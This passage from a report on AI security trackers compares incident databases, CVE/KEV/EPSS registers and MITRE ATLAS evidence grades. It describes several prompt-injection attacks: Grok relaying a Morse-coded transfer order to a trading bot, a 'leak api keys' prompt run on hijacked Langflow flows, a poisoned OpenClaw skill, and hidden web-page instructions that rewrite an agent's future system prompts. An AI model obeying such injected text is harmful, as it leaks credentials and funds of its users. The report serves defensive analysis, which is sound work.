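The MIT AI Risk Initiative's *AI Incident Tracker* fills some of this gap by using a language model to rate incidents reported in the AI Incident Database. It rates each incident in 13 categories of harm, ten of them based on CSET's taxonomy, on a five-level scale from negligible to catastrophic. An analyst can use it to look for incidents with, say, severe financial harm. Adding up the categories gives too large a total, because one incident may appear in several. The "negligible" rating can also mislead, because it includes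 incidents with no reported harm of that type. The tracker relies on the AI Incident Database's selection of events, so agreement between the two isn't independent confirmation.

### Scoring severity

PointGuard AI, which sells security products for AI, launched its tracker in February 2026. Its severity score runs from 0 to 10 and combines five ratings: how important the affected assets are (25% of the total), how easily the problem spreads (20%), how far attackers have got in exploiting it (15%), the role of outside suppliers (15%) and the damage to the business (25%). With PointGuard's ratings for the Meta attack, the calculation is:

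0.25 × 8 + 0.20 × 9 + 0.15 × 9 + 0.15 × 7 + 0.25 × 6 = 7.7

The attack scores 7.7 in PointGuard's main list but 8.2 in the detailed entry, which looks like a simple slip. The ratings are harder to defend. For example, the attack gets 7 out of 10 for suppliers even though, according to the explanation beside that rating, Meta's system depended little on third parties.

Exploitation makes up only 15% of the total score in PointGuard AI's *AI Security Severity Index (AISSI)*, although according to the index the score favours observed evidence over hypothetical worst cases. Raising the exploitation rating from 0 to 10 therefore adds just 1.5 points. In PointGuard AI's *AI Security Incident Tracker*, an attack in which criminals published a backdoored version of LiteLLM, a widely used AI package, scored 7.8. AutoJack, a method of hijacking AI browsing agents that Microsoft researchers demonstrated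 and no criminal is known to have used, received the same score. Real crime also affects the business rating, but evidently not always enough to separate real attacks from demonstrations. Defenders who sort the tracker by score will therefore see the two mixed together.

### The same three events under different rules

Some trackers also count weaknesses that no attacker is known to have used. One is *GenAI & Agentic AI Security Incidents*, an open index that the GitHub user emmanuelgjr maintains. It has more than 7,000 entries. Unlike the AI Incident Database, it has fields for the attack method, any CVE identifiers and the matching MITRE ATLAS techniques. To qualify, an entry must be a real exploitation or misuse, a published vulnerability, a credible attack by researchers, or a security tester's finding with enough detail to reproduce it.

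Three events from 2026 show how much this matters. The first is a published flaw in vLLM, software that runs language models, which let a specially made video exhaust a server's memory. In the second, researchers running controlled tests tricked six AI browsers into sending them login details. In the third, an attacker stole cryptocurrency by asking Grok to translate a message in Morse code and pass it on to a trading bot. The translation was an order to transfer the funds, which the bot carried out.

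| Event | AI Incident Database | GenAI index |
|---|---|---|
| vLLM flaw | Not an incident (an issue at most) | Counts as a published vulnerability |
| AI browser tests | Not an incident (an issue at most) | Counts as a research attack |
| Grok theft | Counts as an incident | Counts as a real exploitation |
| **Total** | **1** | **3** |

If researchers published twice as many flaws and demonstrations next year while thefts stayed level, the index would grow much faster and the AI Incident Database's count wouldn't change. PointGuard's rules allow both documented incidents and demonstrated vulnerabilities, so they would also give a total of three. But its list includes only the vLLM flaw and the browser tests, and its May entries omit the Grok theft, which happened that month. PointGuard's list and the AI Incident Database therefore share none of these three events.

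The index's maintainer adds an entry for every probe in garak, a program that tests language models for weaknesses, and for every attack plugin in a similar tool called promptfoo, so some entries don't record events. The index also imports records from the AI Incident Database, the OECD monitor and MITRE ATLAS, so finding an attack both there and in one of those sources doesn't count as two confirmations.

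Merging so many sources creates further problems. The index's software first merges entries that share a CVE identifier, which could turn two separate thefts through the same flaw into one entry. The OECD's four-day limit can instead split one attack into two. When the index's sources disagree about severity, the software keeps the highest rating, which raises the scores. The index does handle changes well, because it keeps a list of retired entry numbers so that an old citation still leads to the merged record. An analyst can also avoid much of the clutter by selecting the category "real-world".

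### Attacks that use AI

*AI Hacking Incidents*, at hackingincidents.ai, covers cyberattacks in which the attacker used AI. By 17 November 2026 it had 289 entries since January 2023, 177 of them from 2026. The AI Incident Database includes such cases as well as attacks on AI. In its *Incident 1670*, for example, an intruder broke in through a vulnerable programming notebook and then reportedly used an AI agent to steal a company's database.

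*AI Hacking Incidents* is still worth a look for its evidence grades, which trackers of attacks on AI could copy:

- **Confirmed** (146 entries): the model's provider, the victim, a government or the main investigator states that the attacker used AI, and has evidence such as logs or recovered prompts.
- **Strong** (110): a credible security company or agency infers AI use from traces such as the style of the code.
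- **Suspected** (33): AI use is plausible, but the evidence is thin, second-hand or rests on the attacker's own claim.

The boundary between "confirmed" and "strong" isn't always clear. In Incident 1670, the security company Sysdig inferred from the sequence of commands that an agent was choosing them in real time. This finding could count as forensic detail from an investigator or as an inference from traces.

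A case can be graded "confirmed" without a second party having checked the claim. Only 57 of the 289 entries have two or more independent publishers, so at least 89 of the 146 confirmed cases lack them. Outsiders may often be unable to check, since only the company running a model can see its logs. A separate label for independent confirmation would make the grades more useful.

### Who pays for the trackers

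The AI Incident Database belongs to the Responsible AI Collaborative, a tax-exempt organisation that asks for donations and gets substantial support from the Digital Safety Research Institute, part of the UL Research Institutes. The database's small staff probably affects its coverage more than this backing does. Its *About* page lists two incident editors and credits one of them, Daniel Atherton, with 902 new incidents, compared with 93 for the next named contributor. Atherton and McGregor warn that the database probably overrepresents rich countries, prominent companies and English-language news.

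The OECD develops its monitor to inform government policy, with support from the Patrick J. McGovern Foundation. That purpose helps explain why the monitor includes copyright lawsuits and politicians' speeches as well as cyberattacks. The monitor uses OpenAI's models to sort news, including news about OpenAI. This creates a possible conflict of interest, although the monitor did label a Dutch company's copyright lawsuit against OpenAI as an incident in December 2026.

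PointGuard has the most obvious commercial interest. Its entry on the Meta attack includes a section on how its own products address the problem, and a long list of alarming incidents helps sell them. In its launch statement of 18 February 2026, PointGuard AI (2026) said that more than half of its nearly 80 incidents had occurred in the first 90 days of 2026, although only 49 of those days had passed. Ignoring vendors would still be a mistake, because PointGuard's entry explains the cause of the Meta attack better than the records from the AI Incident Database and the OECD do. A sensible analyst would use PointGuard's technical details, check them against the original reports and disregard the score.

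Security vendors also influence volunteer projects. The GenAI index takes material from the blogs of dozens of security companies, many of which sell protection against the weaknesses they publicise, and contributors can submit incidents they reported themselves. The maintainer requires at least one public link for every entry, but a link to a vendor's own blog is enough.

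## Registers of vulnerabilities and of known exploitation

Incident trackers record what happened to particular victims. The furniture shop also needs to know which flaws its own software has and whether attackers are using them. Suppose it built its agent with Langflow, an open-source tool for assembling AI agents by connecting components on a screen. Since May 2025 the US government has listed at least five Langflow flaws as exploited, and each has a public number that the shop can look up. The registers contain far less about the weakness behind the fraudster's email, a model's tendency to follow instructions in the text it reads.

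### How a flaw gets a number and a score

The US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) sponsors the catalogue of CVE identifiers, and the non-profit MITRE runs it. CISA's *Reducing the Significant Risk of Known Exploited Vulnerabilities* describes how a flaw is added to the catalogue. The identifier comes from one of many numbering authorities, which may be software companies, open-source projects, bug bounty services or research groups. The authority reserves an identifier, writes a description, adds at least one public reference and publishes the record.

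The number lets an update notice, a scanning tool and a news story refer to the same flaw, but some numbers are in public use without a published record. On 5 October 2026 Empirical Security, a company that analyses vulnerability data, counted at least 1,983 of these. Tools that read only the official catalogue would miss all of them.

AI software gets CVE numbers on the same terms as other software. As NVIDIA explains, the rules require a weakness in a product that breaks a guarantee of confidentiality, integrity or availability. A bug that lets strangers run code on a Langflow server qualifies. CVE numbers sometimes cover sabotage too. In March 2026 attackers put password-stealing code into Trivy, a security scanner, and the malicious code got its own number, CVE-2026-33634, so that security teams could track the consequences. The backdoored LiteLLM package was probably one of them, according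 to Help Net Security's *CISA sounds alarm on Langflow RCE, Trivy supply chain compromise* (2026).

Most records also have a severity score from 0 to 10 under the Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS). The scorer answers fixed questions, such as whether an attacker needs a password and how much damage a successful attack would do, and a formula turns the answers into a number. This basic score describes only the flaw, so a flaw that attackers never exploit can keep a score of 9.8, and the score doesn't have to change when attacks begin.

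Scorers also disagree about how severe a flaw is. *Ties at the Top* (Martinuz and Ceravolo, 2026) gives the example of a flaw that received a score of 9.9 from one provider and 8.8 from the US government's National Vulnerability Database. Erick Galinkin of NVIDIA told a CVE Program forum (2026) that AI-assisted bug reports can exaggerate severity, especially when a model produces a score directly instead of working through the scoring questions.

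High scores are too common to be a useful warning. *EPSS V5 Is Here*, from Empirical Security, says that a team fixing every flaw that scored 7 or more would have to act on over half of all published flaws. Martinuz and Ceravolo's data cover about 38,500 flaws published between mid-March and December 2025, and CISA had listed only 132 of them, or about 0.3%, as exploited within 210 days. Infosecurity Magazine's *AI Companies to Play Bigger Role in CVE Program, Says CISA* (2026) reports a forecast of 70,135 new CVE numbers for 2026, up from 48,171 in 2025. Jerry Gamblin, who made the forecast, told the CVE forum that the growth partly reflects more organisations reporting flaws, so it doesn't mean that the danger has risen by the same amount.

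### CISA's list of exploited flaws

CISA publishes its own list of flaws that attackers have used, the Known Exploited Vulnerabilities (KEV) catalogue. A flaw has to meet three conditions:

1. It has a CVE identifier.
2. There is reliable evidence that somebody has exploited it in the wild.
3. Affected organisations have a clear remedy, such as an update from the supplier.

Failed attempts and attacks on honeypots (decoy systems set up to attract attackers) count towards the second condition. Scanning the internet for vulnerable machines, doing security research and publishing attack code don't count. A listing is much better evidence than a severity score because it means a real attacker tried to break in, but it doesn't prove that anyone suffered harm.

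The date of a listing can also be misleading. Help Net Security's *Attackers using Langflow flaw for credential harvesting (CVE-2026-55255)* (2026) reported that the security company Sysdig saw an attacker exploit one Langflow flaw on 25 June 2026, 12 days before CISA listed it.

CISA added 324 flaws to its Known Exploited Vulnerabilities (KEV) catalogue between 1 January and 27 November 2026, compared with 224 in the same period of 2025, according to KBY Technologies' *CISA KEV 2026* (2026). Some are in software used to build or run AI systems. eSecurity Planet's *CISA Adds 7 Exploited Flaws as Attackers Target AI Infrastructure* (2026) lists flaws in LiteLLM, Kestra and Starlette among the September additions. On 23 November CISA added a flaw in MONAI Label, a tool for labelling medical images, according to 0dayNews' *KEV Change Log*.

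US federal civilian agencies have to fix listed flaws by a deadline. CISA's *BOD 22-01*, the order that created the catalogue in 2021, generally gave them two weeks, or six months for flaws with a number from before 2021. CISA's *BOD 26-04* (2026), issued on 10 June 2026, ties the deadline to four questions. Is the flaw in KEV? Can outsiders reach the affected machine over a public network? Can attackers automate the whole attack? Would they gain total or only partial control? The answers produce these deadlines, which come from CERT/CC's *How to Use the CISA Response Timeline SSVC Decision Tree*:

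| Attack can be automated | Control gained | In KEV, exposed | In KEV, not exposed | Not in KEV, exposed | Not in KEV, not exposed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | Total | 3 days* | 3 days* | 3 days | 60 days |
| Yes | Partial | 3 days | 14 days | 14 days | 60 days |
| No | Total | 3 days* | 14 days | 14 days | Next major upgrade |
| No | Partial | 14 days | 14 days | 60 days | Next major upgrade |

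*The agency must also check the machine for signs of a break-in.

In the third column of deadlines, an agency gets three days if an exposed machine has a flaw that gives an attacker total control and allows automated attacks, even when nobody has reported an attack. CISA no longer waits for evidence of exploitation when an attack would be both easy and serious. If the machine isn't exposed, however, a KEV listing cuts the deadline from 60 days to three.

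Agencies have 180 days, until 7 December 2026, to start meeting the deadlines, and it is unclear whether they can. CyberScoop's *CISA directive orders agencies to prioritize vulnerability patching in a new way* reports that only 1% of flaws at one large agency fell into the three-day group, while 60% could wait for the next upgrade. Tod Beardsley, who used to run CISA's KEV section, expects three-day deadlines to be frequent and doubts that more than a hundred agencies can meet them. Verizon's figures support his doubt. Organisations fully fixed only 26% of KEV flaws in 2025, down from 38% the year before, and the median time for a full fix was 43 days.

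### Predicting which flaws attackers will use

KEV lists flaws that attackers have already exploited. The Exploit Prediction Scoring System (EPSS), from FIRST, an international forum of incident response teams, gives a daily estimate of the probability that attackers will exploit a flaw somewhere in the next 30 days. Its inputs include the software's maker, the flaw's age, words in the description, CVSS answers, online mentions and published attack code, according to *Conflicting Scores, Confusing Signals*, a 2025 study of scoring systems.

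EPSS also gives each flaw a percentile. In an example from GitHub (2024), a flaw has a 90.534% chance of exploitation and is at the 95th percentile, so 95% of other flaws are less likely to be exploited. The two numbers are easy to confuse, but a flaw can rank above nearly all the others and still have a low probability of exploitation, because attackers ignore most flaws. Neither number reflects the shop's defences or how much it would lose if the flaw were exploited.

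Martinuz and Ceravolo tested whether EPSS is better than CVSS for choosing which flaws to examine. They imagined a team with time to examine only 5% of flaws, choosing by the scores available 30 days after each flaw's publication. Then they checked how many of the chosen flaws CISA added to KEV over the following 180 days. Of the 40 flaws from 2025 that were later listed, the EPSS selection included 16 and the CVSS selection included 5, while 21 were in neither.

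For flaws published in the first quarter of 2026, CVSS caught 4 of 11 and EPSS caught 3. This reversal is mostly luck. The team had 758 places, and 169 flaws scored above 9.8, including one that CISA later listed. That left 589 places for 1,434 flaws that scored exactly 9.8, four of which CISA later listed. The researchers broke the tie by taking the oldest first, which caught three of the four. Choosing at random among the tied flaws would have given CVSS a total of about 2.6 on average (1 + 589 × 4/1,434), slightly fewer than EPSS. With only 11 listings, the result is weak evidence about which system is better.

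The test also leaves out the flaws that needed the fastest response. CISA listed 92 of the 2025 flaws before the 30 days were up, compared with the 40 in the test. EPSS may be weak in these early cases too. *FORGE* (2026), which describes a system for testing attacks on known flaws, cites two studies that found EPSS scores were often low when a flaw entered KEV. One also found that scores were often missing.

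A new version of EPSS came out on 15 June 2026, after the period that Martinuz and Ceravolo studied. Empirical Security, which helps build EPSS, reports that the model's accuracy score rose from 0.514 to 0.633, where guessing would get about 0.025 and a perfect model would get 1. The score doesn't measure how many of the fast cases the new version catches.

### From advisory to attack in 21 hours

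The Langflow flaw CVE-2026-33017 put the people who maintain these registers under severe time pressure. Langflow's server has an address that builds "public" flows, which are agents or other workflows that anyone may use. Langflow would run any Python code included in a request to that address without restrictions, so an attacker could take control with a single request and no password.

Aviral Srivastava found the flaw while studying how Langflow's developers had fixed an earlier one, CVE-2025-3248. The same kind of mistake remained at a different address. CISA had added the earlier flaw to KEV in May 2025 (Paganini, 2025, *U.S. CISA adds Langflow flaw to its Known Exploited Vulnerabilities catalog*).

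Techzine's *Langflow RCE flaw exploited within hours, CISA warns* gives Sysdig's timings for the attacks, and the two dates for KEV come from Help Net Security:

| When | What happened |
|---|---|
| 17 March 2026 | A detailed advisory appears on GitHub |
| About 20 hours later | Attackers scan the internet for vulnerable servers |
| Within 21 hours | Attackers exploit the flaw with Python scripts |
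| After 24 hours | They start collecting settings files and databases |
| 25 March | CISA adds the flaw to KEV |
| 8 April | Deadline for federal agencies |

Nobody had published attack code, so the attackers probably worked from the advisory's description. A prediction based partly on published code would have had less evidence to use. The attackers took keys and passwords that gave access to connected databases. CISA listed the vulnerability eight days after the advisory and set the deadline for fixing it two weeks after that. Today's rules would probably set a three-day deadline for an exposed Langflow server from the outset, which would still have been too slow.

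Help Net Security says the flaw affected version 1.8.2 and earlier, while Techzine says 1.8.1 and earlier. An organization running 1.8.2 could have read Techzine's account and wrongly concluded that it was safe. Installing the newer 1.9.0 would have been the right response under either account.

Following Sysdig's advice not to connect Langflow directly to the internet would have protected the shop before anyone knew about the flaw. A later case gives some support for strict settings in general. The Hacker News' *CISA Flags Langflow RCE, Tomcat, and N-central Flaws as Actively Exploited* (2026) describes an attacker whose AI agent tried to exploit CVE-2026-33017 but failed because the target's configuration was restrictive. The agent then looked for other ways in.

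Martinuz and Ceravolo's counts give a rough idea of how fast attackers usually move against software in general. Of the 132 flaws from 2025 that CISA listed within 210 days, it had listed 70 within a week of publication and 92 within 30 days. For the first quarter of 2026, the figures were 27 and 33 out of 44. More than half of the listings in both groups came within a week, and the attacks generally came earlier. The counts cover only the small minority of flaws that attackers used, so they don't justify treating every new CVE as an emergency.

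CISA listed another Langflow flaw, CVE-2025-34291, in May 2026, according to Rankiteo's *CISA adds Langflow Vulnerability to Known Exploited Vulnerabilities Catalog*. The flaw that Sysdig saw in June required an update to version 1.9.2. A later one, CVE-2026-9198, affected every version from 1.0.0 to 1.10.0, according to the Cyber Security Agency of Singapore's *Active exploitation of Critical Vulnerability in IBM Langflow OSS*. CISA listed it on 5 August with a deadline of 7 August, although no details of the attacks were public. An organization that installed 1.9.0 in March would have needed at least two more updates by August.

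### Weaknesses without a version number

The June flaw, CVE-2026-55255, let any logged-in user run another user's flow by supplying its ID, because Langflow never checked who owned the flow. Sysdig observed an attacker doing this with the prompt "leak api keys" to get at the keys inside the hijacked flows, which give access to other services. The CVE record covers the missing ownership check, which version 1.9.2 fixes, but no Langflow update can stop a model from following such a prompt.

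The fraudster's email exploits a model's tendency to obey injected text, which would have trouble meeting the conditions for KEV. The tendency isn't confined to one version of one product, so it has no CVE identifier of its own. It also has no clear remedy, since nobody knows how to remove it completely. KEV could therefore leave it out even if criminals exploited it every day. CISA's guidance also describes exploitation as running malicious code, and the email contains only English. That wording may be less of an obstacle, because CISA listed CVE-2026-55255 even though the attacker ran the victim's own flow.

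Attacks on a company's own online service are also hard to list. When hackers took over Instagram accounts through Meta's support assistant, only Meta could fix the assistant. Other organisations had no update to install, so they could not have acted on an entry in the Known Exploited Vulnerabilities (KEV) catalogue.

One solution is to assign identifiers to flaws in AI applications but not to flaws in models. Minutes of the CVE Board (2025) describe a draft guide from its AI working group on when flaws in AI products should get CVE identifiers. The guide covers prompt injection and bugs in loading model files. The group told the board that most problems arise in applications of AI models, not in the models. NVIDIA takes much the same position.

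This would work quite well for the furniture shop's agent if a software company sold it to other shops. The company could get a CVE number for the agent's ability to open every customer's record in response to one customer's email, then issue an update that restricts the database account. The model would be just as easy to trick, but the update would remove the worst consequence. The underlying mistake already has a standard label. CIRCL's *CWE 1427* describes software that builds prompts in a way that prevents the model from distinguishing a user's text from the developer's instructions. CWE is a list of types of weakness, so an analyst can use the label to group similar flaws in different products.

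The approach is less suitable when one injection works on many companies' products, since each product might need its own number and its own fix. *FLARE-AI* (2026), which proposes a system for reporting flaws in AI, points out that coordinating a response is particularly hard when a flaw affects several AI systems. The rules are also unsettled. The working group's guide was still a draft in October 2025. The CVE Program's forum in July 2026 dealt mainly with the large number of bug reports that AI produces, and ended without clear agreement on how far the programme should change.

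### Registers and rewards for AI flaws

The AI Vulnerability Database (AVID) accepts weaknesses that don't fit the CVE rules. It has two kinds of entry. A "vulnerability" is a weakness with its own identifier and a short description, and a "report" is a concrete example of one, so several reports can support the same vulnerability. This structure suits prompt injection, because one vulnerability entry could collect evidence from many models and products.

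AVID has very few entries. Krawczyk and colleagues found 40 vulnerabilities on its website, 13 from 2022 and 27 from 2023, and only ten reports, two of them from 2025. The CVE catalogue added more entries than that on an average day in 2025. Krawczyk and colleagues also say that AVID doesn't cover deployed systems, but the report they use as an example, on biased ratings of a sentence about films, is labelled "Deployment". Even if AVID does cover deployed systems, the shop is unlikely to find its agent there. For now, AVID is more useful as a set of categories that other registers could borrow.

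The Open Worldwide Application Security Project (OWASP), a non-profit that publishes security guidance, has an AI Vulnerability Scoring System for rating severity. It starts from a CVSS score and accounts for the agent's features, such as its autonomy and access to tools. An injection could then score higher against an agent that issues refunds than against a chatbot that only answers questions. This addresses a weakness of CVSS, but the score isn't evidence that anyone has attacked the agent, and it isn't used in CISA's four questions.

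Companies can also invite reports directly, and some pay for them through bug bounties. Of the vendors that Piao and colleagues studied, 17% said which reports about AI flaws they would accept, 44% didn't mention AI, and the remaining 39% either rejected such reports or had no channel for them. Piao and colleagues also set out the case for treating AI flaws like any others, on the grounds that a command that leaks private data is a vulnerability whether it works on a database or a language model. A vendor that took this view could reward someone who got fifty customers' addresses out of the shop's agent, without first deciding whether the model was at fault. Other defenders would learn about the attack only if the vendor or the finder published it.

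## Registers of attack techniques graded by evidence

A CVE identifier matters much less once everyone has updated the flawed product, but the attack method can keep working against other products for years. MITRE records these methods for AI systems in its public register, ATLAS. Since September 2025, it has graded each method by the strength of the evidence for it. The furniture shop could check these grades to see whether anyone outside a laboratory has hijacked an agent and made it send data out.

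### How ATLAS describes an attack

According to CyberDefenders' *What Is MITRE ATLAS?*, MITRE started ATLAS in 2020 with Microsoft and other contributors, and adopted its current name a year later. ATLAS has the same structure as ATT&CK, MITRE's older register of attacks on ordinary computer networks. A tactic is the attacker's goal at one stage of an attack, such as stealing passwords. A technique is a way of achieving that goal, and some techniques have sub-techniques for particular variants.

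The data file for the July release of MITRE's *ATLAS* (2026) lists 16 tactics. Fourteen come from ATT&CK, because intruders do much the same things in a company's network whether or not they are targeting a model. The other two are specific to AI. AI Model Access covers ways of reaching a model, from sending it queries to obtaining full knowledge of its internals. AI Attack Staging covers preparations such as training a copy of the target model to practise on.

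In these terms, the fraudster's email to the furniture shop has at least two steps. Hiding an instruction in the email is indirect prompt injection, which belongs to the tactic Execution. Getting the agent to send back fifty addresses is Exfiltration via AI Agent Tool Invocation, which belongs to the tactic Exfiltration. Separating the steps is useful because a defender needs to block only one of them to stop the theft, as the shop's mail filter did without blocking the injection.

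ATLAS links techniques to mitigations (its term for controls) and to case studies. Each case study describes one attack as a sequence of steps, gives the tactic and technique used in each step, and names the target and whoever carried out the attack. It is labelled an "incident" if the attack was hostile, or an "exercise" if it was a test by researchers or a company's own staff. CyberDefenders describes an example of each. In a realistic exercise in 2020, Microsoft's testers queried an internal model that allocated cloud resources until they could build a working copy, then used the copy to find inputs that made the real model approve requests it should have refused. The incident took place in 2016, when Twitter users taught Microsoft's chatbot Tay to post abuse.

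CyberDefenders also says that the case studies are real attacks on real systems. Raff and colleagues checked such cases and showed that this is misleading if "real attack" means one by a hostile attacker. An analyst should read the mark in a record first.

The register has grown quickly. In the table below, the September figures come from MITRE's *Updates* (2025) and the November figures from Vectra AI's *MITRE ATLAS explained*. The May figures come from CyberDefenders, except for the number of mitigations, which comes from EC-Council.

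| Release | Tactics | Techniques | Sub-techniques | Mitigations | Case studies |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| September 2025 | 15 | 66 | 46 | 26 | 33 |
| November 2025 | 16 | 84 | 56 | 32 | 42 |
| May 2026 | 16 | about 101 | about 69 | 35 | 57 |

The number of techniques and sub-techniques rose from 112 to about 170 in eight months. This increase doesn't measure growth in attacks, because MITRE can add a technique when a criminal has used it, when a researcher has published it, or when someone has split an old entry into finer ones. Contributors' interests also affect what gets added. MITRE developed the agent techniques in the September release with Zenity, which sells security for AI agents.

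### Feasible, demonstrated, realized

The same September release introduced a field called "technique maturity", which has three possible values:

- **Feasible:** the technique has worked in a research or academic setting.
- **Demonstrated:** it has worked in a red-team exercise, where friendly specialists play the attacker, or in a demonstration on a realistic AI system.
- **Realized:** a hostile attacker has used it in a real incident aimed at an AI system.

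If a university group got a small test model to obey instructions in an email, the technique would be graded "feasible". The furniture shop's hired tester extracted fifty addresses from a realistic copy of the agent, which would raise the grade to "demonstrated". If a fraudster got the addresses from the live system, the grade would become "realized". It is less clear how MITRE would grade the shop's near miss, because its definition of "realized" mentions only use in an "incident", whereas CISA's catalogue of exploited flaws also counts failed attempts.

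The ATLAS grade records only the furthest point a technique has reached, not how often or how recently attackers have used it, or how certain the facts are. A single doubtful account of a crime could therefore give a technique the same grade as a hundred well-documented ones. The tracker *AI Hacking Incidents* does grade certainty, with labels running from "suspected" to "confirmed", so a defender would want both grades.

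It can also be hard to find the evidence behind a grade. In the July 2026 file, the technique Acquire Public AI Artifacts (collecting a target's published models, data or software) is graded "realized" but lists no references. To find out which attacker did this, an analyst would have to search the case studies for a step that uses the technique. One of its sub-techniques, collecting datasets, is graded only "demonstrated", so someone who read the parent entry alone could wrongly conclude that attackers had been caught collecting datasets. Counting the entries at each grade can also mislead, because a parent and its sub-techniques are separate entries that may rest on the same evidence.

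### Four attacks on OpenClaw

OpenClaw, formerly ClawdBot, is an open-source assistant that people run on their own computers and talk to through messaging apps. It can run commands and use its owner's accounts without asking for approval at every step. It spread quickly in early 2026, and security researchers began examining it. On 9 February, MITRE (2026) published an investigation of four attacks, which it dated between 25 January and 3 February.

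The earliest attack needed little skill. A researcher searched for the title of OpenClaw's control page on Shodan, a search engine for internet-connected machines, and found hundreds of these pages open to anyone. PromptRiskDB's *Exposed ClawdBot Control Interfaces Leads to Credential Access and Execution*, a copy of the ATLAS record, lists the data they exposed, including keys for Anthropic's models and credentials for Slack and Telegram. The researcher could also type instructions to the agents, and used this to gain full control inside the container, the walled-off part of the computer where the agent ran.

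A day later, researchers put a poisoned "skill", an add-on that gives OpenClaw a new ability, on ClawdHub, a public site for sharing skills. It contained a malicious prompt that could make the agent run any code the attacker chose. The researchers also exploited weaknesses in the site's interface to make the skill look trustworthy, and it reached more than 4,000 downloads within an hour. Since they were showing how easily trust could be faked, that figure is a poor estimate of how many people installed the skill.

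The attack dated 1 February combined several OpenClaw settings, so that a user who clicked one malicious link could lose control of the whole computer. The flaw is recorded as CVE-2026-25253. In the last of the four, the security company HiddenLayer built a web page with hidden instructions for any OpenClaw agent that read it. The agent ran a script that added the attacker's instructions to its future system prompts, the instructions it receives at the start of each session. From then on, the attacker could send it new commands remotely.

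MITRE drew the four attacks as a single graph, which makes it easier to see which techniques they share. A technique used in several attacks is a good place for a defence, because blocking it would interrupt all of them. The common techniques were direct and indirect prompt injection, invoking the agent's tools, and changing the agent's configuration.

MITRE then matched techniques with grades and mitigations. These are some of the entries:

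| Technique | Grade | Mitigations |
|---|---|---|
| Prompt injection (direct, indirect or triggered) | Demonstrated | Guardrails; restricting tool use when the agent handles untrusted data |
| Poisoning the agent's memory or conversation | Demonstrated | Hardening the memory, separating parts of the agent, logging, and others |
| Supply-chain compromise through AI software | Realized | Limiting the permissions of the agent's tools |
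| Supply-chain compromise through a model | Realized | Controlling access to stored models and data |
| Exfiltration through the agent's tools | Realized | Human approval; guardrails; restricting tool use on untrusted data |
| Changing the agent's configuration | Demonstrated | Still under investigation |
| Getting the user to open a malicious link | Demonstrated | Still under investigation |
| Escaping from the container to the computer | Demonstrated | Still under investigation |

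Changing the configuration was one of the techniques the attacks had in common, but MITRE had no mitigation for it. All three entries without mitigations are steps in the one-click attack, and PromptRiskDB's *OpenClaw 1-Click Remote Code Execution* has no defences for that case either. OpenClaw's users could still use the CVE identifier to look up which versions had the flaw. A technique register can lack a mitigation while a vulnerability register lists a fix, because a developer can repair one product long before anyone has worked out general advice.

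The investigation also produced seven new techniques, which MITRE described as unique to OpenClaw, but the table doesn't mark which seven they are. Memory poisoning, changing the agent's configuration, taking credentials from that configuration, collecting data from AI services and exfiltration through tools can't be among the seven, because they had all been in ATLAS since September 2025. "Unique to OpenClaw" also seems to conflict with MITRE's statement in the same paragraph that attackers or testers had already used all the techniques elsewhere. Perhaps MITRE meant that the seven were new to the register. The table is still relevant to owners of other agents, because any agent that stores what it reads and acts on it later could have its memory poisoned.

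### Incidents without an attacker

Researchers carried out all four attacks in MITRE's OpenClaw report, which contains no evidence that a criminal had tried any of them on OpenClaw. The report still uses the word "incidents", as does Sundar (2026) in *MITRE ATLAS OpenClaw Investigation Discovers New and Likeliest Techniques*, which says the incidents revealed the techniques "adversaries rely on".

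The underlying ATLAS records describe the cases more accurately than the announcement does. In PromptRiskDB's copies, the exposed-interface and one-click records are marked "Exercise", and so is *OpenClaw Command & Control via Prompt Injection*, which covers HiddenLayer's attack. MITRE calls the poisoned skill a proof of concept. By the definitions used here, all four are demonstrations, and a tracker that recorded them as security incidents would be wrong.

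The exposed control pages come closest to being an exception. Those agents belonged to real people and the researcher read real credentials, so confidentiality had arguably already been breached. But there was no known hostile attacker. The finding doesn't show whether one had run the same search earlier, and the owners are best placed to know, if they kept logs.

That record could also mislead an analyst because the last two of its ten steps never happened. The researcher "could have" copied private conversations, and "could have" impersonated the owner by sending messages. These steps help explain the danger, but software that counts the techniques in each case would count exfiltration here just as it would in a real theft. Before using ATLAS for statistics, someone has to read the steps and separate what the attacker did from what the attacker could have done.

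The overlap between the four attacks is weaker evidence than it looks in the graph. Researchers chose what to try, and they tend to try prompt injection on a new agent because they know it usually works. If four burglary experts each tested a house by picking the front lock, a diagram of their routes would show that the lock is weak, but not that burglars come in that way. The graph is good evidence about how OpenClaw is built, which is what a developer needs when deciding where to add a check. Sundar's word "likeliest" needs evidence about what real attackers do.

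### When a grade is a guide to likelihood

MITRE's report recommends using attack maturity "as a proxy for real-world likelihood". *MITRE ATLAS Grows through Collaboration with CTID and Industry* (Cunningham and Dotter, 2026) makes a similar case for a new filter on the ATLAS website, which lets users sort techniques by grade to help them prioritise. This approach has some merit, because when a technique has worked for a criminal, someone trying to make money thought it worth the effort, which no laboratory test can show. As Apruzzese and colleagues showed with phishing pages, many techniques that work well in papers are never used successfully by criminals.

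The inference is strongest when the attackers in the record wanted something the defender also has, and got it by a method that would also work against the defender. For example, criminals had a reason to plant a backdoor in LiteLLM, the AI package discussed earlier, because developers install packages from public sites without reading the code. People install OpenClaw skills in the same way. So the grade "realized" for supply-chain compromise through AI software is a fair reason to expect criminals to put malicious skills on sites like ClawdHub, even though the malicious skill in MITRE's report came from researchers.

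The row below it in MITRE's table is a worse guide. Compromise through a tampered model is also graded "realized", but none of the four OpenClaw attacks involved a tampered model, so the grade must come from some other system. Its relevance to a particular OpenClaw user depends on where that user's model comes from. Someone who downloads weights from a stranger is at greater risk than someone who pays a large provider for access.

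A technique can also keep its grade after the systems it exploits become rare. In 2016, attackers exploited Tay, a chatbot that learned from its users while it was running. Under MITRE's definition, the technique stays "realized" however few systems still learn this way, because the attack did happen. A grade should fall only if the original evidence turns out to be wrong.

A bigger difficulty is that some attacks are much easier to notice than others. Suppose criminals use one technique against five companies, and each attack independently has a 30% chance of becoming public in enough detail for MITRE to record it. The chance that MITRE can record at least one is 1 − 0.7^5, or about 83%. Suppose they also use a second technique against twenty companies, but it leaves few traces, so each attack has only a 1% chance of becoming public in that way. The chance is then 1 − 0.99^20, or about 18%.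 The second technique will probably have the lower grade even though it is four times as common.

In the July ATLAS file, for example, searching journals and conference proceedings for information about a target has the lowest grade, "feasible". Attackers can obviously do this, but they leave no trace when they do, and nobody writes an incident report about it.

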